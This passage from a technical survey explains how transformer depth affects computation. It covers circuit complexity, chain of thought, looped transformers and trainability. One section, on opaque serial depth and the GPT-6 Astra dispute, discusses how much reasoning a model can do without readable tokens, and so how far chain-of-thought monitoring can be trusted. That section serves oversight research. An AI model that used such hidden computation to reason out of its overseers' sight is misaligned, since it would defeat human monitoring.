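so depth and width should grow in proportion. Eight times the parameters would call for twice the width and twice the layers. The loss from limited size would then fall as N^(−1/3), close to the exponent of 0.34 in the Chinchilla formula. Developers have followed something between the two rules. The ratio of width to depth doubled from the first GPT to GPT-3 and is nearly the same in Llama 3.1 405B as in GPT-3.

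Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, argue that this is far too deep. They propose that adding layers beyond about 2.43·ln(width) raises the loss. For GPT-3 that limit is 23 layers, and the model has 96. They trained 30 transformers, of which these are the largest:

| Size | Layers | Width | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 12 | 2,560 | 2.847 |
| 1B | 24 | 1,792 | 2.821 |
| 1B | 48 | 1,280 | 2.839 |
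| 1B | 64 | 1,152 | 2.897 |
| 1B | 80 | 1,024 | 2.978 |
| 3B | 16 | 3,840 | 2.553 |
| 3B | 24 | 3,072 | 2.534 |
| 3B | 40 | 2,432 | 2.519 |
| 3B | 56 | 2,176 | 2.585 |
| 3B | 72 | 1,792 | 2.681 |
| 7B | 32 | 4,096 | 2.298 |
| 7B | 64 | 2,816 | 2.417 |

Very deep, narrow models clearly did worse. But the best model of each size has more layers than the proposed limit allows, which is 18 for the best 1B model, 19 for the best 3B model and 20 for the best 7B model. At 3B, the 16-layer model, which was within its limit, had a higher loss than the 40-layer one. The best 7B model has one layer for every 128 units of width, the same ratio as GPT-3.

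The experiments are also too small to settle the question for the largest models. Only two of the models tested have about 7 billion parameters. Both have at least 32 layers, and the deeper one has 7 per cent fewer parameters. Every model used the same peak learning rate, although the best rate usually changes with depth, so a poorly suited rate may account for part of the deep models' higher loss. Fahim and Karim ran each configuration only once, so small differences, such as the 0.018 between 24 and 48 layers at 1 billion parameters, are unreliable.

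Fahim and Karim's rule for dividing computing power between depth and width has a more basic problem. They derive the rule by setting the penalty for excess depth to zero. The remaining formula depends on depth and width only through the total number of parameters, so every shape with the same total is equally good and the derivation can't favour wide models. They themselves say that applying their results to models with more than 100 billion parameters would require much larger experiments.

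## Which problems need more steps than a fixed stack of layers can take?

A 96-layer language model passes every token through the same 96 layers, whether the text has ten tokens or a million. Attention sums over more tokens in a longer text, but adding in pairs combines a million numbers in 20 steps, so the number of sequential steps hardly depends on the input length. This limits how many dependent steps in a row the model can complete before it writes its next token. The limit is mild for several important problems, which can be solved if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. A model can also gain steps without new layers by writing down intermediate results or reusing layers.

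### A ball under five cups

Put a ball under the first of five cups in a row, then swap the cups at these pairs of positions:

1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5, 1–5, 2–4, 1–3, 3–5

The first five swaps take the ball to positions 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1. The sixth leaves it at 1, and the last two take it to 3 and then 5. Each position depends on the one before, so anyone following the ball has to take the swaps in order, and a thousand swaps take a thousand steps.

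Several people can finish sooner if they combine swaps before they know where the ball is. Two swaps in a row have the same effect as one rearrangement, which a list of five numbers can describe by giving the new positions of cups 1 to 5. For example, the first two swaps move cup 1 to position 3, cup 2 to position 1 and cup 3 to position 2, which gives the list 31245. Four people can each combine one pair of swaps, and others can then combine the results in pairs:

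| Round | Rearrangements |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31245, 12534, 54321, 52143 |
| 2 | 51234, 34125 |
| 3 | 53412 |

The last list starts with 5, so the ball that started at position 1 ends at position 5. Each round halves the number of lists, so eight swaps take three rounds, a thousand take 10 and a million take 20.

A transformer can also work this way, because attention gives each token access to results computed at other tokens. But its layers allow only a fixed number of rounds, and this method needs more rounds as the number of swaps grows.

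### What a fixed depth can compute

A cleverer method might need the same number of rounds for any number of swaps. Nobody has found such a method for five cups or proved that none exists.

Complexity theorists study this question with threshold circuits, whose gates output 1 if enough of their inputs are 1. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length. Each gate can read any number of inputs, so TC⁰ includes multiplying long numbers and sorting lists. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) builds on earlier proofs that a transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in TC⁰.

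The five-cup problem belongs to NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length. It is among the hardest problems in NC¹, so a fixed-depth threshold circuit for it would lead to one for every problem in the class. Most researchers believe that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can follow five cups through an unlimited number of swaps. With four cups or fewer, the rearrangements have enough structure for a fixed-depth circuit to track them.

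### How far a few more layers go

The cup problem is an example of a regular language, a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise in one reading from left to right. For five cups the machine needs 120 states, one for each order of the cups. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that for every regular language, a transformer with

4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers

can recognise all strings of length up to n. Four more layers therefore double the length. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 swaps, and 80 layers are enough for about 262,000. Merrill and Sabharwal give higher figures, 107 and 440,000, because they leave out the rounding.

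Their other main result concerns graph connectivity: given n points and the one-way links between them, does any path lead from point s to point t? Many deductions have this form, with each link standing for "if this, then that". The construction doubles the length of the paths it knows about in every round. Let B_k(i, j) be true if a path of at most 2ᵏ links leads from i to j. Then

B_{k+1}(i, j) is true if, for some point m, B_k(i, m) and B_k(m, j) are both true

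Each round takes two layers, and the whole construction takes 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers for n points. It can therefore handle 128 points with 32 layers and 2.1 billion with 80. But it also needs n³ blank tokens as working space, which is about 2 million tokens for 128 points and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion. In practice, memory would limit the number of points long before depth would.

Width is a poor substitute for these extra layers. A transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in TC⁰, even if its width grows polynomially with the input length n. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, the width would have to grow faster than any power of n to solve the hardest problems in NC¹.

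Merrill and Sabharwal note that, unless another common conjecture is false, even logarithmic depth is not enough for some problems that an ordinary program solves quickly, such as working out the output of an arbitrary circuit.

### Depth and width in training

To find out whether training needs the same depth as the theory, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on 100 million sequences of rearrangements of five objects. The model had to give the combined rearrangement at every position. They then recorded the longest length at which it was still right at least 95 per cent of the time. The lines they fitted to the results give these lengths:

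| Layers (width 512) | Length | Width (6 layers) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 23 | 128 | 9 |
| 12 | 55 | 256 | 16 |
| 18 | 132 | 512 | 23 |
| 24 | 313 | 1,024 | 30 |

Doubling the length took 4.8 more layers, a little more than the four in the construction. Doubling the width added only about seven positions. If that trend continued, a six-layer transformer would need a width of several hundred trillion to match one with 24 layers.

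The extrapolation goes far and rests on only four widths. Merrill and Sabharwal also counted only the best of several training runs for each shape, so a typical run would have done worse. Still, the results match the theory unusually closely, given that it describes which weights exist rather than which ones training finds.

### A hierarchy that needs no conjecture

In some settings, every added layer provably helps. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025), in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, studied transformers that round their numbers to a fixed precision everywhere except inside the sums of attention. The test problems are to recognise languages L_n, whose strings are made of n alternating blocks of the letters a and b. For example, aabbba belongs to L₃. They proved that a transformer with k layers can recognise L_{k+2} but not L_{k+3}, however wide it is.

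The proof removes one layer at a time. A first layer of this kind can count the letters so far and compare the totals, for instance to check whether there are twice as many a's as b's. The two totals can be plotted as a point that moves right with every a and up with every b. Each comparison divides the plane with a straight line. Any large enough rectangle contains a smaller one, still large, that none of these lines crosses. While the point stays inside the smaller rectangle, no comparison changes its answer, so the first layer contributes nothing that depends on the string.

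Yang and colleagues fix the beginning and end of the string so that its middle stays inside such a rectangle, which lets them remove the layer. They repeat this until one layer is left. A single layer can only compare totals, so it cannot distinguish strings with the same letters in a different order, but membership in the language still depends on that order.

They also trained transformers on these languages to see how well they handled longer strings than those in training. In each row, the theory predicts success from the depth in the second column on:

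| Language | Layers needed in theory | 2 layers | 4 layers | 6 layers | 8 layers | 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L₄ | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| L₆ | 4 | 8% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| L₈ | 6 | 6% | 52% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| L₁₀ | 8 | 2% | 6% | 49% | 96% | 98% |
| L₁₂ | 10 | 0% | 1% | 4% | 30% | 62% |

The prediction holds well up to L₁₀. For L₁₂, ten layers are enough in theory, but the trained network reached only 62 per cent.

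These languages are easy for threshold circuits and lie well inside TC⁰, so the hierarchy depends on the limited precision and settles nothing about the five cups. The results on transformer depth therefore have different standings:

| Result | Does it depend on an unproved conjecture? |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic depth is enough for regular languages and connectivity | No |
| A transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in TC⁰ | No |
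| No fixed depth is enough for five cups and any number of swaps | Yes, that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹ |
| No fixed depth is enough for connectivity on graphs of every size | Yes, and the same conjecture implies it |
| With fixed precision, each added layer allows new languages | No |

Yang and colleagues also describe two earlier separations. Sanford and colleagues showed in 2024 that following a chain of k lookups through a text takes a number of layers proportional to log k, but their result relies on a conjecture about parallel computers. Chen and colleagues proved, without any conjecture, that a network with k + 1 layers can feasibly apply k + 1 functions in turn, while one with k layers would need an impractically large width.

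### Chain of thought as extra steps

A language model receives the tokens it has already written as input, so it can store intermediate results in its output. This intermediate text is called its chain of thought. In the cup problem, the model can write the new order of the cups after each swap. The next pass then has to apply only one swap to that order, which takes the same few layers however long the sequence is.

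With a chain of thought, a model of fixed depth can follow any number of swaps that fits in its context, but slowly. A thousand swaps take at least a thousand written tokens, or 32,000 layers in sequence for a 32-layer model. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction does the same job in a single pass of 45 layers. A short chain of thought does not help much with such problems, because a model whose written steps grow only as the logarithm of the input length still solves only problems in TC⁰. With a longer chain, the number of steps can keep growing without any change to the model, which allows it to imitate an ordinary program one instruction at a time.

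With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token the model writes carries at most 17 bits, while the residual stream holds thousands of numbers. But in an ordinary transformer, a result from the last layer can reach the first layer again only through a written token, because attention passes results only to later layers.

### Using the same layers again

A looped transformer applies some of its layers several times before it writes a token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built one with 3.5 billion parameters and only eight distinct layers. Two layers, P, process the input x. Four more, R, run r times, and the last two, C, produce the prediction:

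e = P(x)

s_i = R(e, s_{i−1}), for i = 1, …, r

prediction = C(s_r)

The starting state s₀ is random. Each loop receives e again, so that the result depends on the input rather than on the random start. With 32 loops, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

During training, Geiping and colleagues drew the number of loops at random, averaging about 32, so that the model would work with different numbers of loops. To save memory, they computed derivatives through only the last eight loops. Their first attempt failed because the internal states of all the tokens became nearly identical. In the second, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop and predicted text no better with 32 loops than with one. Changing the normalisation and lowering the learning rate solved the problem.

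More loops improved the finished model's answers, by an amount that varied with the task:

| Loops | Layers in sequence | ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | SciQ (mostly recall of facts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 23.0% | 84.8% |
| 8 | 36 | 32.5% | 91.5% |
| 16 | 68 | 34.4% | 93.6% |
| 32 | 132 | 38.2% | 93.5% |

When the model also wrote out its reasoning, its score on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, rose from zero with one loop to 34.8 per cent with 32. The useful number of loops also depended on the prompt. On ARC-Challenge, the score stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt had no worked examples, and after about 32 when it had at least 25.

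Geiping and colleagues also trained a version that used the middle layers only once. After 180 billion tokens, it scored 1.8 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 9.0 per cent for the looped model. The two models had the same number of parameters, so the comparison shows what looping adds at a fixed model size. It doesn't show whether looping is the best use of computing power, because the looped model did far more arithmetic per token.

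*SMELT*, a September 2026 paper, comes closer to answering that question. According to Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, it compared looped and ordinary transformers with equal compute per token and similar numbers of parameters. Running the middle half of the layers twice cut the training compute needed to reach a given loss by an estimated 7 to 18 per cent. Raschka also cites experiments in which looping improved multi-step mathematics but left the amount of memorised information almost unchanged, as one would expect if storing facts depends on the number of weights and reasoning depends on the number of steps.

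### Opaque serial depth

Developers read a model's chain of thought to check how it reached an answer, so they want to know how much the model can compute without writing anything. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a measure of this called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of operations that does not pass through something people can read, such as a written token.

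Each operation may have at most two inputs, so adding n numbers takes ⌈log₂ n⌉ steps. Take a network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU units and one output. The first hidden layer takes two steps, a multiplication and a ReLU. The second takes four, because it also adds four numbers in pairs, which takes two steps. The output layer needs no ReLU and takes three, for a total of nine. A network's true depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Finding it is usually infeasible, so published figures are upper bounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds of 4,490 for the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models and 11,662 for the largest.

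Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, written at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, allow each operation to be any function of two 32-bit numbers. This brings the smallest Gemma 3 model down to 1,954, so figures from the two papers are not comparable. For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and a text of S tokens, they give the approximation

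L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

GPT-3 has 96 layers, a width of 12,288 and room for 2,048 tokens, which gives

96 × (4 × 14 + 11 + 17) = 96 × 84 = 8,064

Doubling the width would add only 4 to the 84, and doubling the length of the text would add 1. Doubling the number of layers would double the whole result, so the opaque serial depth of an ordinary transformer depends mostly on how many layers it has.

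Depth has grown slowly. Sheffield and colleagues found that depth in open models rises roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token. If parameters grow as the square root of training compute, depth grows as the eighth root of compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, depth would then grow by a factor of 5^(1/8), or about 1.22, each year and double every three to four years. No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000.

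A few models are deeper than their layer counts suggest, sometimes for trivial reasons. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeatedly rescales small tables of 16 numbers, the same kind of normalisation that keeps hyper-connections stable. It does this twice in each of its 61 layers, at about 100 steps each time, which adds about 12,200 steps to its depth. Sheffield and colleagues consider this a flaw in their measure, because such small calculations cannot contain hidden reasoning.

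Other designs would increase depth much more. Repeating a whole forward pass k times multiplies the depth by k. Some experimental models reason by feeding their final internal state, instead of a written token, back into the first layer. A thousand such steps would make the opaque serial depth a thousand times that of a single pass.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's forthcoming model GPT-6 Astra used recurrent depth, another name for looping. Kahn (2026) collected reactions in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the method and taking it further.

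OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the computation graph of its frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He added that chain-of-thought monitoring was becoming less reliable, but for reasons that did not depend on architecture. Pachocki did not confirm that Astra loops. Raschka thinks it probably does, but points out that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also match Pachocki's description. In either case, Astra writes a chain of thought, since looping only adds computation before each token.

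A factor of two is hard to interpret because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the paper's authors, objected that the number of loops might be a setting that OpenAI had kept low for now and could easily raise. The essay *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* gives some reason to doubt that raising it would be worthwhile. The model that Geiping and colleagues built averaged 32 loops in training, but the largest published looped model, with 20 billion parameters, uses only two.

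Tests without written reasoning suggest that Astra is a large improvement. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports results on 37 benchmarks that leave no room for such reasoning. Astra scored at least 98 per cent on ten of them, whereas the earlier GPT-5.5 had reached the top of the scale on only four. A model's time horizon is the time a person needs for tasks that the model succeeds at half the time. The post estimates Astra's time horizon at between 8 minutes and an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes, and describes this as a marked acceleration. The range is wide because many of the tests had become too easy to measure the improvement.

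*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* found a similar improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol on questions that require several facts, each needed to look up the next. Its author calls the study unsystematic and acknowledges that Astra may sometimes have reached an answer without going through every step.

### Depth as a proxy for ability

Greater depth could explain part of Astra's improvement. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* cites experiments on open models in which models with 1.3 times as many layers had twice the time horizon when they didn't write out their reasoning. At that rate, doubling the layers would increase the horizon about six times. But according to the essay, other differences between the models affected this estimate, and extra loops may help less than extra layers because they reuse the same weights.

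However, depth alone is a poor guide to a model's ability. The Redwood formula gives DeepSeek-V3, which has 61 layers of width 7,168 and a context window of about 131,000 tokens, an opaque serial depth of about 5,200. That is a third less than GPT-3's, yet DeepSeek-V3 is far more capable. Better data, more training and more parameters can all improve what a model does in the same number of steps, especially if the model was using only about half its layers to build on earlier results.

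If the conjecture about TC⁰ is true, a limit on depth can rule out some computations, such as following five cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps. The limit is much weaker evidence about what a model can do in a few thousand operations. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving asked experts on circuits about this and reported that they agreed a bound on depth is useful only if it is very low. Developers can calculate opaque serial depth before they train a model, so it is a convenient warning of a change in design. But only tests on the trained model can measure how well it reasons without writing out its steps.

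## Can training find the functions that depth makes possible?

A deep network can represent functions that a shallow network would need an impossibly large width to represent, but gradient descent learns only some of them. It provably fails to learn a version of the sawtooth function, and trained networks have far fewer linear regions than their layers allow. Training does better when the target has simpler parts that a shallow network can learn, because later layers can build on them.

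### Linear regions in trained networks

The maximum number of linear regions grows exponentially with depth, but networks with ordinary weights have far fewer. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, proved that the average number of regions along a line segment in the input space of a newly initialised network is proportional to the number of units, regardless of the number of layers. They then trained networks on the MNIST digits to a test accuracy of 95 to 98 per cent. The number of regions along a line dipped early in training and then recovered, but it stayed within a small factor of the number of units throughout.

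Their second paper, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), covers regions in more dimensions. With N units and d inputs, a newly initialised network has about Nᵈ/d! regions if N is much larger than d, again regardless of depth. For three hidden layers of 32 units, the difference from what the best weights can do is large. The right-hand column uses the lower bound of Montúfar and colleagues:

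| Inputs vary along | Regions expected at the start of training | Regions that suitable weights can make |
|---|---|---|
| A line | about 96 | at least 33,792 |
| A plane | about 4,608 | at least 34.7 million |

Hanin and Rolnick also trained networks to memorise random labels for random points in a plane, a task that rewards having many regions. The number of regions rose by only a small factor, and when the task became too hard, training failed altogether.

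A unit creates a boundary between regions wherever its total crosses zero, so to create many boundaries, the total has to cross zero many times. That takes either very steep slopes or small swings with a bias placed precisely among them. Standard initial weights provide neither, so on average a unit in a late layer adds about as many boundaries as one in an early layer. According to the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), Tseran and Montúfar found similar averages for maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums.

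The theorem assumes moderate slopes, which training could in principle make steeper, and the experiments used small networks. Hanin and Rolnick suggest that depth may help optimisation more than it helps networks express complicated functions. Counting regions can't establish this on its own, because two networks with the same number of regions may place them very differently.

### Why small changes ruin the sawtooth

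The sawtooth network gets its many pieces from folds that line up exactly. When Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of such a network, the number of pieces dropped sharply.

Each copy of the triangle map adds pieces only where its input crosses 1/2. If the slopes are 1.9 and −1.9 instead of 2 and −2, the peak is 0.95 instead of 1. The next copy then receives no input above 0.95, so the pieces that later copies would have made from higher inputs disappear. Each copy multiplies the number of pieces by about 1.9 instead of 2, so after 100 copies only around a hundredth of the 2¹⁰⁰ pieces remain.

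The remaining pieces also move, because each copy nearly doubles any earlier error. On the input 0.3, ten exact copies give 0.8, but ten copies with slopes of 1.98, an error of 1 per cent, give 0.54. A network that is almost right can therefore have nearly as high a loss as one that is completely wrong, so the loss gives gradient descent little guidance.

### Parity: easy to represent, hard to learn

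Shallow networks can have the same trouble. In the parity problem, each of d inputs is 0 or 1, and the target h_S(x) depends on an unknown subset S of them. It is 1 if the inputs in S contain an even number of ones and −1 if the number is odd. With two inputs, both in S, this is exclusive-or.

One hidden layer is enough to represent any parity. Let s be the number of ones among the inputs in S, which is a weighted sum with weights of 1 and 0. Three ReLU units make a spike at a whole number k:

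spike_k(s) = ReLU(s − k + ½) − 2·ReLU(s − k) + ReLU(s − k − ½)

This is ½ at s = k and 0 at every other whole number. Placing a spike at each odd number gives

h_S = 1 − 4·(spike₁ + spike₃ + spike₅ + …)

so 45 hidden units are enough for 30 inputs. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained networks with 10 hidden units per input, far more than necessary. At around 30 inputs, training made no visible progress beyond guessing.

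Their explanation is that the gradient is almost the same whichever subset is correct. For the squared loss ½(p − h_S)², where p(x) is the network's output, the argument has four steps:

1. Different parities are uncorrelated. For example, the parities of {x₁} and {x₁, x₂} agree when x₂ = 0 and disagree when x₂ = 1, so the average of their product is zero.
2. Let g_j(x) be the derivative of the output with respect to weight j. The derivative of the loss is the average of p·g_j minus the average of h_S·g_j. Only the second average depends on S.
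3. There are 2ᵈ possible subsets. Because their parities are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of 1, the squares of the averages of h_S·g_j, added up over all the subsets, cannot exceed the mean square of g_j. In the same way, the squared coordinates of an arrow cannot add up to more than its squared length.
4. For a typical subset, the square is therefore at most the mean square of g_j divided by 2ᵈ. Adding up over all the weights gives a limit of G²/2ᵈ, where G² is the sum of the mean squares of all the g_j.

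With 30 inputs, the part of the gradient that depends on S is typically no larger than G/33,000. A gradient estimated from B random examples has an error of about G/√B, so detecting this part takes about 2³⁰ examples, or a billion. With 100 inputs, this part is smaller than G by a factor of about 10¹⁵. The argument does not depend on the network's architecture, so adding layers would not help.

Each example is a linear equation modulo 2, so Gaussian elimination usually finds S from little more than d examples. Averaging over examples hides this information. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that gradient descent with small enough batches can learn parities in polynomial time, but only from carefully constructed initial weights. The obstacle is therefore serious for ordinary training, but it doesn't apply to every gradient-based method.

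### Must a shallow network be roughly right first?

*Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) proposed as a general rule that gradient descent will not teach deep networks a problem on which shallow networks do no better than chance. The paper studied the Cantor set, which is formed by repeatedly removing the middle third of every interval. Points in the remaining intervals are labeled 1, and points in the gaps are labeled −1. A deep network can fold the intervals onto one another, so it can represent the labels after n rounds of removal with 2n + 1 layers of width 10.

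A shallow network's accuracy depends on where the negative examples lie. If half the examples are negative and they are spread evenly over the gaps from five rounds, a network that recognises only the gaps from the first two rounds classifies 70 per cent of examples correctly. If the negative examples all lie in the smallest gaps, recognising the larger gaps does not help.

Gradient descent fails in the second case. After many rounds the remaining intervals have a tiny total length, so the random hinges of a new network almost certainly miss them all, and the network is linear on each interval. The positive and negative examples in each interval have the same average position, so their effects on the gradient cancel out and training cannot start.

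As with Telgarsky's sawtooth, the proof needs extremely fine detail. For 77 layers of width 10 and 99 per cent confidence, it needs 38 rounds, which leave intervals about 10⁻¹⁸ wide. But Malach and Shalev-Shwartz saw a similar effect with only five rounds of a two-dimensional version and 50,000 training examples. When the negative examples were spread over all the gaps, deeper networks did better, and wide enough networks of depth five made almost no errors. Accuracy fell drastically, though, when most of the negative examples lay in the smallest gaps. On the Sierpinski triangle, another fractal, the position of the negative examples made no difference to wide networks, possibly because that problem was easier overall.

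Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) proved part of the general rule in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*. A network that always outputs 0 has a loss of 1 in their setup. Suppose that every depth-three network below a certain very large width has a loss of at least 1 − 1/α, where α grows faster than any polynomial. Then T steps of gradient descent on a deeper network lower its loss by at most a polynomial factor times T²/α, which is almost nothing for any practical T.

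The reason is similar to the one for parity. Near standard initial weights, the derivative of the output with respect to any weight changes only gradually with the input, so a depth-three network can approximate it. If the target is nearly uncorrelated with every function that depth-three networks compute, it is also nearly uncorrelated with these derivatives, and the gradient is tiny. Gradient descent therefore cannot learn Telgarsky's sawtooth, rounded to 1 and −1, even with a network deep enough to represent it.

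The theorem requires exact gradients over the whole input distribution, a fixed number of inputs and smooth activation functions, so it doesn't cover ReLU or training on random batches. It also doesn't cover the functions that Eldan and Shamir or Daniely used to separate depth two from depth three, because shallow networks seem able to approximate them slightly. In 2021, nobody knew whether deeper networks could learn those functions to high accuracy.

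Depth can still help a lot under this rule, which only requires a shallow network to do slightly better than chance. A deep network may then do far better. This is the usual pattern on real data. On CIFAR-10, for example, Urban and colleagues' best network with one convolutional layer did far better than guessing, and their best network with eight made fewer than half as many errors.

### How simple steps can guide training

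Intermediate goals can make a hard problem learnable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed a network k small images, each containing a sloping line, and asked whether the number of lines sloping one way was even or odd. When they trained the network on this final answer alone, learning became much slower as k grew, until it made no progress. When they also trained the first part of the network to recognise each line's slope, it learned much faster, even though the extra labels gave it no new capacity.

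Sometimes the target function itself provides such steps. In 2021, Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues introduced staircase functions, such as

f(x) = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂…x₁₀

where each input is 1 or −1. Multiplying such inputs gives their parity, so the last term alone would be very hard to learn. Among 30 inputs there are about 30 million possible sets of ten. In the staircase, x₁ is correlated with the target by itself, so training can find it first. It can then find x₁x₂ by testing which other input to multiply by x₁, and so on. Each step has at most 30 options, so there are no more than 300 to test in all. Abbe and colleagues proved that a deep network can learn such functions efficiently if training proceeds layer by layer.

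Missing steps make the search harder. If the target contains x₁ and x₁x₂x₃x₄ but nothing in between, training has to find the right three new inputs at once from 3,654 possible combinations. Abbe and colleagues later called the size of the largest such jump the function's leap.

Merrill and Sabharwal's transformers may have benefited from steps of this kind, because tracking rearrangements at every position gave them many short, easy problems as well as long ones.

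The random hierarchy model, which Francesco Cagnetta and colleagues published in 2024, applies a similar idea to data with a simple grammar. A class label expands into s symbols, each of these expands into s more, and so on for L levels. Every symbol has m interchangeable expansions, or synonyms, and the data include all of them. The network receives only the bottom row of symbols and must predict the label.

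In their experiments, deep networks needed a number of examples of order

(number of classes) × mᴸ

With eight classes, eight synonyms, two symbols per expansion and three levels, this is 4,096 training examples, out of 16.8 million possible inputs. Networks with one hidden layer needed a number of examples that grew in proportion to the number of possible inputs. Deep networks can use synonyms because all the synonyms of a symbol have the same correlation with the label. Once there are enough examples to reveal these correlations, the network can represent synonyms alike and repeat the process one level up. If low-level groups of symbols had no correlation with the label, as in parity, deep networks could not learn this way.

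### A function that a deep network learns layer by layer

These results explain how a deep network can learn, but a full separation also needs a proof that shallower networks fail. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, which Yunwei Ren, Zihao Wang and Jason Lee published in July 2026, proves both for what they call deep quadratic functions. For eight inputs, each 1 or −1, an example is

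f(x) = (1/√3) · [½(x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈) + (1/√2)(x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈) + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈]

Every level multiplies together pairs of products from the level below, and each contributes a third of the mean square of f. The definition allows any pairing, so the network has to discover which inputs belong together. Each layer can use the original inputs and the products that the previous layer kept:

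| Layer | What it can multiply | New products it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The 8 inputs | x₁x₂, x₃x₄, x₅x₆, x₇x₈ |
| 2 | The inputs and the 4 pairs | x₁x₂x₃x₄, x₅x₆x₇x₈ |
| 3 | The inputs, the 4 pairs and the 2 products of four | The product of all 8 |

A layer first computes every product of up to two of its available features. Training then adjusts the layer's weights one at a time to bring a weighted sum of these products closer to the target. In layer 1, the average of x₁x₂·f(x) is 1/(2√3), so the weight of x₁x₂ moves to about 0.29. The average of x₁x₃·f(x) is zero, so the weight of x₁x₃ stays near zero and the algorithm removes it. If a layer can form the same product in two ways, the first weight adjusted accounts for it and leaves almost no error for the second to correct.

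With 1,024 inputs, each layer tests about 2 million of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible products. The target's lower levels make this search possible. If the target were only the product of all the inputs, no single input or pair of inputs would correlate with it, and layer 1 would pass nothing to layer 2.

Ren and colleagues proved that this method learns any deep quadratic function of d inputs with log₂ d + 1 layers, using a number of examples and steps polynomial in d. The guarantee is very conservative. For eight inputs and an error of 0.1, ignoring constants, it requires more than 40 billion examples, although only 256 different inputs exist. The required number grows roughly as the tenth power of d.

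The result agrees with the rule that a deep network can learn a target only if a shallow one can roughly approximate it. With eight inputs, the products of pairs account for a third of the target's mean square, and with 1,024 they still account for a tenth. A shallow network can learn this part, and a deep one can continue from there.

### Why a fixed number of layers falls short

The proof that shallower networks fail replaces each activation function with a polynomial. This works because a smooth function is close to a polynomial over its usual range of inputs. Stacking layers multiplies the degrees of these polynomials. If the number of layers is fixed and the weights are moderate, the degree of the whole network grows only as a power of log d, so for large enough d it is far below √d.

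A product of √d or more inputs is uncorrelated with every polynomial of lower degree, so the network captures none of these products. The products account for at least a third of the target's mean square, and Ren and colleagues conclude that the network's root-mean-square error is at least 1/4. A network whose depth grows with log d avoids this limit because each layer can double the degree.

The limit on the weights is essential. Without it, one hidden layer can compute a deep quadratic function exactly, by using the ReLU spikes from the parity problem for each product. This takes 36 units for eight inputs and 15,360 for 1,024. ReLU is not smooth, but smoothness alone does not rescue the argument, because a single cosine unit can compute any of these products:

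x₁x₂…x_k = cos((π/2)·(k − x₁ − x₂ − … − x_k))

The theorem excludes this solution only because its weights are too large. With d = 1,024 inputs, the cosine network's weight matrix stretches some vectors at least 50-fold. For one hidden layer, the theorem allows a factor of at most d^(1/512), which is about 1.014.

Such a tight limit also makes the comparison with the deep network uneven. Ren and colleagues show how to convert the trained deep network into a standard form whose weight matrices stretch vectors by a factor of up to about 5. Even for a single hidden layer, the theorem allows a factor that large only when the number of inputs has more than 350 digits. The separation is therefore a result about extremely large problems. Some limit on the weights is still reasonable because standard initial weights keep the factor bounded as networks grow, although training can increase it.

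### From layer-by-layer to ordinary training

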